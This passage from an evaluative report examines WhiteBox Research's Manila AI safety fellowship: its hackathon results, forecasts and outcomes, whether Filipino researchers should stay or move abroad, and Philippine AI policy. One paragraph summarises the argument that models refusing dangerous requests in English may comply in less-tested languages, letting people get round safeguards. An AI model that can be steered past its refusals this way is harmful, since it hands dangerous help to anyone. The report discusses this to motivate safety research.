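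- **Third place, AI Security Evaluation Hackathon, 25–27 May.** Four fellows, with advice from Reynoso, built a test of whether models refuse dangerous questions. They won $300.

WhiteBox presented both results as early signs of its fellows' research ability. The third-place finish is the better evidence because the whole team were fellows. Only one of the three winners on 6 May was a fellow, and he worked with a graduate employed as a machine learning engineer.

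Even a win by fellows alone would be weak evidence that they could become researchers. A hackathon prize goes to a promising idea after three days of work, and the AI and Democracy event drew only 23 final entries. Researchers have to keep going for months, often after their first idea fails, and produce something other people can check and use. The fellowship had also selected people who were already good at hard problems, including an informatics olympiad medallist, and some might have placed without any training.

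The participants liked the course. Ten of the 13 answered a survey about the Trials, rating their likelihood of recommending it at 9.5 out of 10 on average. If the other three had each given 5, the average would have been about 8.5, still roughly the team's target. Average interest in a career in interpretability or safety research also rose, from "neutral" to considering it one of their top three career plans.

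These answers show that fellows enjoyed the teaching and that it was probably good. But fellows gave them before the research phase began, about a free course, to organisers they had seen every Saturday for more than two months. The answers also don't show whether fellows will go on to work in AI safety. Publishing work is a harder test, and most of Anthropic's fellows have done so, though they started with far more experience.

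### The forecasts and what followed

The team published its estimated chances of meeting its own goals, which is unusual for a small non-profit. It averaged three people's estimates and also opened public prediction markets on the goals. All the forecasts assumed full funding for a second cohort.

| Goal | Forecast | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows solve or make substantial progress on at least four open problems by the end of September 2024 | 54% | Six fellows were working on one each; Tan's final reports give no total |
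| At least one fellow enters a safety research fellowship, job or grant, at least half-time, by the end of 2024 | 75% | Apart invited five fellows to its lab; the reports name no one who took up such a place |
| At least four fellows spend ten hours a week or more on safety training or interpretability projects by the end of 2024 | 79% | The reports give no number |

In those final reports, Tan accounted for the money and linked to a separate retrospective on the first cohort. He did not state the results there or say how the prediction markets had resolved, so the reports are not enough to score any of the three forecasts or to judge whether the goals were met.

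The first forecast was fairly optimistic. At least four of the six fellows, each working alone, had to succeed. The team put the probability at 54%, which is what it would be if each fellow had an independent 60% chance. Sixty per cent is high for a beginner's first research project, even with a modest standard for success.

The goal of placing a fellow matters most, because the team listed failure to get its best fellows into a further programme, job or grant as one of the main ways the project could fail. The team also lowered this goal over time. The founders originally aimed for three serious researchers, but by spring 2024 the target was one fellow in a full-time research fellowship, and by that summer a half-time place was enough. The place also had to be "counterfactual", meaning the fellow would not have got it without WhiteBox.

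The team first put the chance of meeting this goal at 52% and raised it to 75% in July, after Apart's invitations. But Apart regularly offered the best teams at these hackathons a chance to join its lab, as it announced in *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society*. Much of the team's new confidence therefore came from the same hackathon results. A place in the lab would be real progress, but less than admission to MATS, and the team acknowledged that some fellowships were harder to enter than others.

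The team's goals for January to May 2025 were progress on eight more open problems (which it gave a 55% chance), two more fellows in safety positions (65%) and four more fellows continuing to study ten hours a week (89%). Each estimate assumed that the matching 2024 goal had been met. Multiplying each one by the estimate for its 2024 goal gives the chance of meeting both, about 30% for the open problems, 49% for the positions and 70% for continued study. The team was much more confident that fellows would keep learning than that they would produce research.

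The fellowship's second cohort ran on less money than its organizers wanted. The $93,200 grant covered their smaller budget, which paid for 2.75 full-time-equivalent staff over eight months instead of 3.75 over nine. The organizers aimed for at least 12 people to complete the training and ten to complete the research phase. Tan's reports do not show how many people enrolled or finished, because he put the second cohort's progress in the same linked document as the retrospective.

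The region-wide third round is harder still to trace. In spring 2024 the team envisioned a full-time course of one to two months, but by summer they were considering only a bootcamp. Tan did not mention a third round in his final reports. The only hint of a wider reach is in Reynoso's biography for the *Intro to AI Safety Talk*, according to which he mentored WhiteBox fellows "in the Philippines and across APAC" (the Asia-Pacific region). The biography doesn't include how many fellows there were or whether they came to Manila.

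## Staying in the region or moving abroad

WhiteBox Research trained its fellows in Manila but judged itself partly by whether they got into programmes elsewhere, especially MATS in Berkeley. Its founders also wanted a Southeast Asian hub that would, as WhiteBox wrote in 2023, "diversify and complement the work being done in London and the Bay Area". The two aims fit together if people train at home, gain experience abroad, and then come back or keep working with those who stayed, but if they leave for good, Manila ends up supplying researchers to the existing hubs.

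A Filipino who finishes a course like this can look for work at home, work remotely for a foreign organisation, or move.

### What a researcher gains by moving

Many of the arguments for moving abroad come from Ryan Carey's replies to Brian Tan's 2020 request for feedback. Carey thought a researcher generally needed collaborators, a professorship, or both, and he named the United States, Britain and Canada as the main countries for safety research. He recommended that a Filipino who wanted to be a professor at home first get a degree from one of the world's top 30 universities, which would mean studying abroad. He also suggested telling readers that starting a degree in the US or UK makes it easier to get a work visa and a job afterwards. When it came to a safety career based in the Philippines, he answered "Maybe, but it's hard", and said the person would need either a start-up that offered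 remote software work or a long-term university job.

Gaurav Yadav had a related doubt about WhiteBox in 2023. He thought another hub might be useful, but that people interested in alignment might get more out of visiting Berkeley, and he wasn't sure how to reconcile the two views.

Pivotal Research's nine-week fellowship in London is an example of such a visit. Fellows meet a mentor and a research manager every week and work alongside about 25 peers. Strong projects can get up to six months of further funding, and Pivotal approved about 90% of extensions in its last cohort. WhiteBox also arranged weekly mentor calls, so the main advantages of London are the extra supervision, the peers and the funding to continue. Pivotal's 129 alumni have gone on to places such as Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute. But Pivotal accepts only about 3% of applicants, and those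 it accepts would probably do well in many settings.

Pay is another reason to leave. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) reports a comparison by an AI safety worker at a discussion of the Philippines. An internship at an American or British non-profit might pay $26 an hour, while a job at a big consulting firm in Manila would pay $650 a month, or about $4 an hour. This is one person's estimate, but there would still be a gap even if the figures were quite inaccurate.

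It also complicates the founders' argument about cheap living. The flat they priced at $250 to $400 a month would take 38% to 62% of that Manila salary, so the city isn't cheap for someone who has a local job rather than a foreign grant.

### Who cannot leave

The WhiteBox team replied to Yadav in a comment written mainly by Clark Urzo. They agreed that Berkeley was worth visiting for people who had the means, but expected that many potential researchers in Southeast Asia would find the trip expensive or hard to arrange, and that Manila would be easier to reach. Renan Araujo likewise cited visas as one thing that keeps talented people out of the hubs.

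Filipinos need a visa even for a short visit to the United States or Britain, so an applicant accepted to a nine-week programme can lose the place if the visa comes too late. A foreign degree, which Carey suggested, leaves more time to arrange the move, but it takes years and may require a scholarship. The founders counted the Philippines' lax visa rules for foreigners among Manila's attractions, but Tan's updates to donors don't mention any foreign researcher who moved there because of them.

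The need for more hubs is clearest for people in mid-career. An engineer with children, a mortgage or parents to look after may be willing to change fields but not countries, and the safety field wants experienced people. WhiteBox, however, chose fellows with an average age of 21, and people that young usually have fewer such commitments. A programme for working engineers in Manila would have fitted the argument for more hubs better.

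More hubs might also make the field's thinking more varied. People who share offices, funders and friends can end up making the same mistakes, and a group on another continent might notice them. WhiteBox's first cohort was unlikely to notice such mistakes, since its fellows were beginners and most of those who did research worked from Neel Nanda's list. Independent views would have to come later, from people who stayed in the region long enough to set their own agenda.

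The main argument against new hubs is that researchers benefit from being near one another. If a hub persuades someone to stay in Manila instead of moving to London, that person may be less productive. New hubs also have trouble getting started, because employers want to be near researchers, who want to be near jobs. WhiteBox Research made a small start by renting an office until May 2025 and offering former fellows space there, but they still needed someone to pay them.

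The team therefore had a good answer to Yadav for people who cannot move, but not for those who can.

### Two Filipino careers

Kyle Reynoso's career is an example of local training followed by relocation. He graduated in computer science from the University of the Philippines Diliman in 2023, taught at WhiteBox, and then worked on interpretability as a research fellow at Pivotal. He wrote, when explaining why he was donating to projects on Manifund, that his WhiteBox jobs had "counterfactually led" him to spend considerable time on technical safety research. He later spoke at an introductory talk for AI Safety Diliman in Quezon City, Metro Manila, which had 25 recorded attendees.

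This is good evidence that working at WhiteBox could lead to a place in a hub, but weaker evidence about the fellowship, because Reynoso was on the staff and already worked as a machine learning engineer when he joined.

Ayrton San Joaquin, who grew up in Cainta, just outside Metro Manila, left much earlier to study in Singapore. His thesis was on data privacy and the poisoning of training data. He collaborated on it with Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, and published part of it at a leading computer security conference. Yale-NUS College says he later worked at AI Standards Lab, developing risk management standards through the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

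San Joaquin also came back to speak at an event with WhiteBox Research. Thirty-six people attended, either in Manila or online. His path supports Carey's advice about foreign degrees and collaborators, because a student in Manila would have had far less chance of writing a thesis with Google Brain.

Both men have helped people at home after working abroad, which partly answers the worry that everyone who leaves is lost to the region. But a hub needs people who will supervise beginners for years, which is a much larger commitment than giving an evening talk. A hub can also lose its organisers as well as its researchers, as WhiteBox did when Tan moved to London.

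### Working remotely

Remote work avoids the need for a visa and lets a researcher earn foreign pay while paying Philippine prices. Carey thought such jobs were hard to find in 2020, but there are now more remote programmes that could lead to one.

Apart Research runs weekend hackathons that people can enter from anywhere. It invites promising entrants to spend four to six weeks developing their ideas, and the best entrants go on to a fellowship of four to six months. By November 2025 it had drawn more than 5,000 participants and supported 105 fellows, who had produced 22 peer-reviewed publications. It also counted 30 placements at other organisations. Tan called the hackathons "a great global on-ramp" and urged more funders to support Apart.

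Far more people can try AI safety research than can make a living from it. The 30 placements amount to less than 1% of the participants, though Apart intends to admit many people and take only a few to the end. If all 30 were former fellows, more than a quarter of the fellows found a place.

Apart also competes with local training on cost. It estimates that supporting one person costs about $6,000, with $1,000 for the development stage and $5,000 for the fellowship, not counting donated computing. WhiteBox spent $8,400 for each fellow who reached its research phase. However, Apart looks for people who already have technical experience, while WhiteBox taught many of the prerequisites. For a beginner in Manila, the two work best in sequence, with WhiteBox first, and Apart's invitations to five WhiteBox fellows suggest that this was possible. Apart says it is at capacity and needs more money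 to support all its qualified applicants.

Some remote programmes pay well. AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026* offers $12,000 for eight weeks of full-time alignment research, roughly what the Manila consulting job would pay in a year and a half. It calls for a strong background in machine learning, so most fellows who have just finished WhiteBox would struggle to get in. Neither programme is evidence that permanent remote jobs have become easy to find, which was Carey's original point.

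Time differences also make it harder to work remotely with researchers abroad. When organisers scheduled an online discussion for 10 a.m. in Manila, it was 3 a.m. in Britain and 10 p.m. the previous evening on the US east coast, according to DOST-ASTI's *AI Safety Asia and DOST presents Virtual Roundtable* (2024). Researchers can schedule a weekly call around the time difference, but getting quick help with a failed experiment is harder. A local office would at least give remote researchers colleagues who work the same hours.

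### Singapore as a nearer hub

For Filipinos, Singapore is becoming an alternative to London and Berkeley. It has an AI Safety Hub and a government-backed AI Safety Institute at Nanyang Technological University. In 2025 the institute was the only Southeast Asian member of the international network of such institutes, according to Chua and colleagues. FAR.AI, an American non-profit that does technical safety research, opened its first foreign office in Singapore in July 2026. It is working with a Singaporean regulator to test how chatbots persuade people, as it announced in *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026).

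Anthropic also plans a presence in Singapore, following OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *OpenAI, Nvidia and KPMG among major firms*. These offices may not bring many safety research jobs. The Next Web's *OpenAI plants its first overseas applied-AI lab in Singapore* describes OpenAI's new lab as a unit for deployment and partnerships, not frontier research. FAR.AI did not say in its announcement how many people its office will employ.

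Filipinos need a work pass to take a job in Singapore, but they can visit without a visa, which makes it a practical place for short courses and meetings. Lexley Villasis, who won a hackathon with Reynoso in 2024, was previously outreach director for an AI safety camp that brought Southeast Asians to Singapore.

If more organisations choose Singapore, the regional hub that WhiteBox wanted may grow there instead of in Manila. This would still help Filipino researchers, who could train at home and look for mentors and jobs much closer than London. It would weaken the case for building a full hub in Manila, but not for teaching there.

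### Why the region might matter

The team said little about why the field needs people from Southeast Asia in particular. They cited the region's geopolitical relevance without elaborating, and so did Araujo when he funded them.

Carey had suggested one explanation in 2020. The Philippines is close to China, has territorial disputes with it in the South China Sea, and belongs to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Filipino diplomats and policy experts might strengthen trade and treaties between ASEAN, China and the United States. This could reduce the risk of war between China and the United States, and therefore the pressure for a technology arms race. Carey said this wasn't his area of expertise. Tan had not considered this an accessible path, but now found it plausible and asked how it would work in practice. Each step in the argument is uncertain, and none requires interpretability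 researchers.

Ee and Kraprayoon (2025), who work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, give more direct reasons in *AI safety needs Southeast Asia’s expertise and engagement*. They argue that the rest of the world would benefit from the region's knowledge.

One reason is that a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but comply when someone makes it in a language its developers tested less. Anyone anywhere can then use that language to get round the safeguards. The other reason is that organised groups run large online scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. Americans lost an estimated $3.5 billion to such networks in 2023. To work out how much AI would help these groups, researchers need to understand how they operate.

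The language argument is convincing, but it doesn't require researchers to stay in the region, since a Filipino in London can test a model in Tagalog. Knowledge of scam networks is harder to gain from abroad because it depends on contact with local police, banks and victims. Ee and Kraprayoon support both building local capacity and spending time abroad, and they want exchange programmes for doctoral students and senior researchers.

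Chua and colleagues make the wider political case that the United States, China and Europe are setting the rules for AI while Southeast Asia has too little say. Their report comes from AI Safety Asia, a non-profit that Chua co-founded, and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. It draws on six discussions with more than 30 panellists. Kraprayoon is among its contributors, so the two publications are not independent.

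The report also defines AI safety broadly, to include unfairness, misinformation and job losses as well as catastrophes. Even if Southeast Asia needs a voice on all these matters, training alignment researchers in Manila may not be the way to provide it. The report lists WhiteBox as a Philippine case study, but describes only its purpose and funders.

### AI policy in the Philippines

When Tan asked in 2020 whether Filipinos should work on AI policy at home, Carey doubted that it was very important, because so little AI research was happening there. AI Safety Diliman sees the lack of local research as a reason to work on policy. It argues that because the Philippines imports systems that foreign companies train, the country needs to work out how to govern their use. Its examples include biased hiring software and election deepfakes.

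Carey's doubt still applies to the most extreme risks. A Philippine law can do little about how a company in San Francisco trains its next model, but it can affect how local employers, schools and courts use the model, and the stakes there are large. Outsourcing, which includes call centres, makes up about 9% of the Philippine economy and employs around 1.3 million people, according to Chua and colleagues, who also counted four broad AI bills in the Philippine Congress by mid-2025.

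WhiteBox had a small part in this debate. Together with an institute of the Philippine science department, it supported AI Safety Asia's online Manila roundtable. DOST-ASTI announced the 90-minute session for 25 October 2024, but Chua and colleagues date it to November, so the organisers may have postponed it. Panellists complained about low pay for AI talent and poor consultation, including one public comment period of only ten days. The four bills would create several new agencies whose work might overlap with that of existing departments.

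By 2026 AI Safety Diliman, with Villasis as president, had taken on the policy work more directly. Nine projects appear in AI Safety Diliman's *AI Governance Accelerator Project Demo Day*, on subjects from schools to the courts. Three of them show the range:

- **The AI bills.** "Legislating for a Country We Are Not" is about how the bills misread the Philippines' place in the global AI supply chain.
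- **Outsourcing.** Researchers hold workshops with workers on how AI is changing their tasks, productivity targets and monitoring.
- **Political answers.** Another team asks language models about the impeachment of Sara Duterte, the vice-president. They check whether the models take sides, and whether the answers change with the language or wording of the question.

These projects need people who know Philippine institutions, so there is a stronger reason to base them in Manila than there is for most interpretability research. Manila Bulletin's article was published before the presentations and covers the projects' aims but not their findings. The group also relies on outside help from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, its fiscal sponsor.

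### Whether interpretability training helps with governance

Some of what WhiteBox taught carries over to policy work. Someone who has seen an experiment succeed on one prompt and fail on another will be more careful about claims that a model is safe. That experience would be useful in the impeachment study, where a small change in wording might change a model's answer. But the study looks at what models write, which doesn't require examining their neurons. A course in evaluations, which WhiteBox considered adding, would be better preparation.

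Most of the problems the Manila panellists raised were not technical. Improving consultation and reducing overlap between agencies requires lawyers and civil servants who understand how government works. *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* similarly finds that ASEAN countries are better at writing AI principles than at building the talent and public-sector capacity to enforce them. A government may need a few technically trained advisers, but a five-month interpretability fellowship is an indirect way to train them.

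San Joaquin did move from technical research to writing standards, but through a foreign university and for European rules. Staying has clear advantages for someone who wants to shape Philippine policy, because contacts in Congress and the civil service are easier to make in Manila than in London. Finding a job at home is harder. In August 2026 the University of the Philippines was still advertising a webinar on why people should enter the field there, UP Intelligent Systems Center's *Making the case for working on AI safety and governance*. Graduates who are persuaded will still need a local employer whose pay can compete with $26 an hour.
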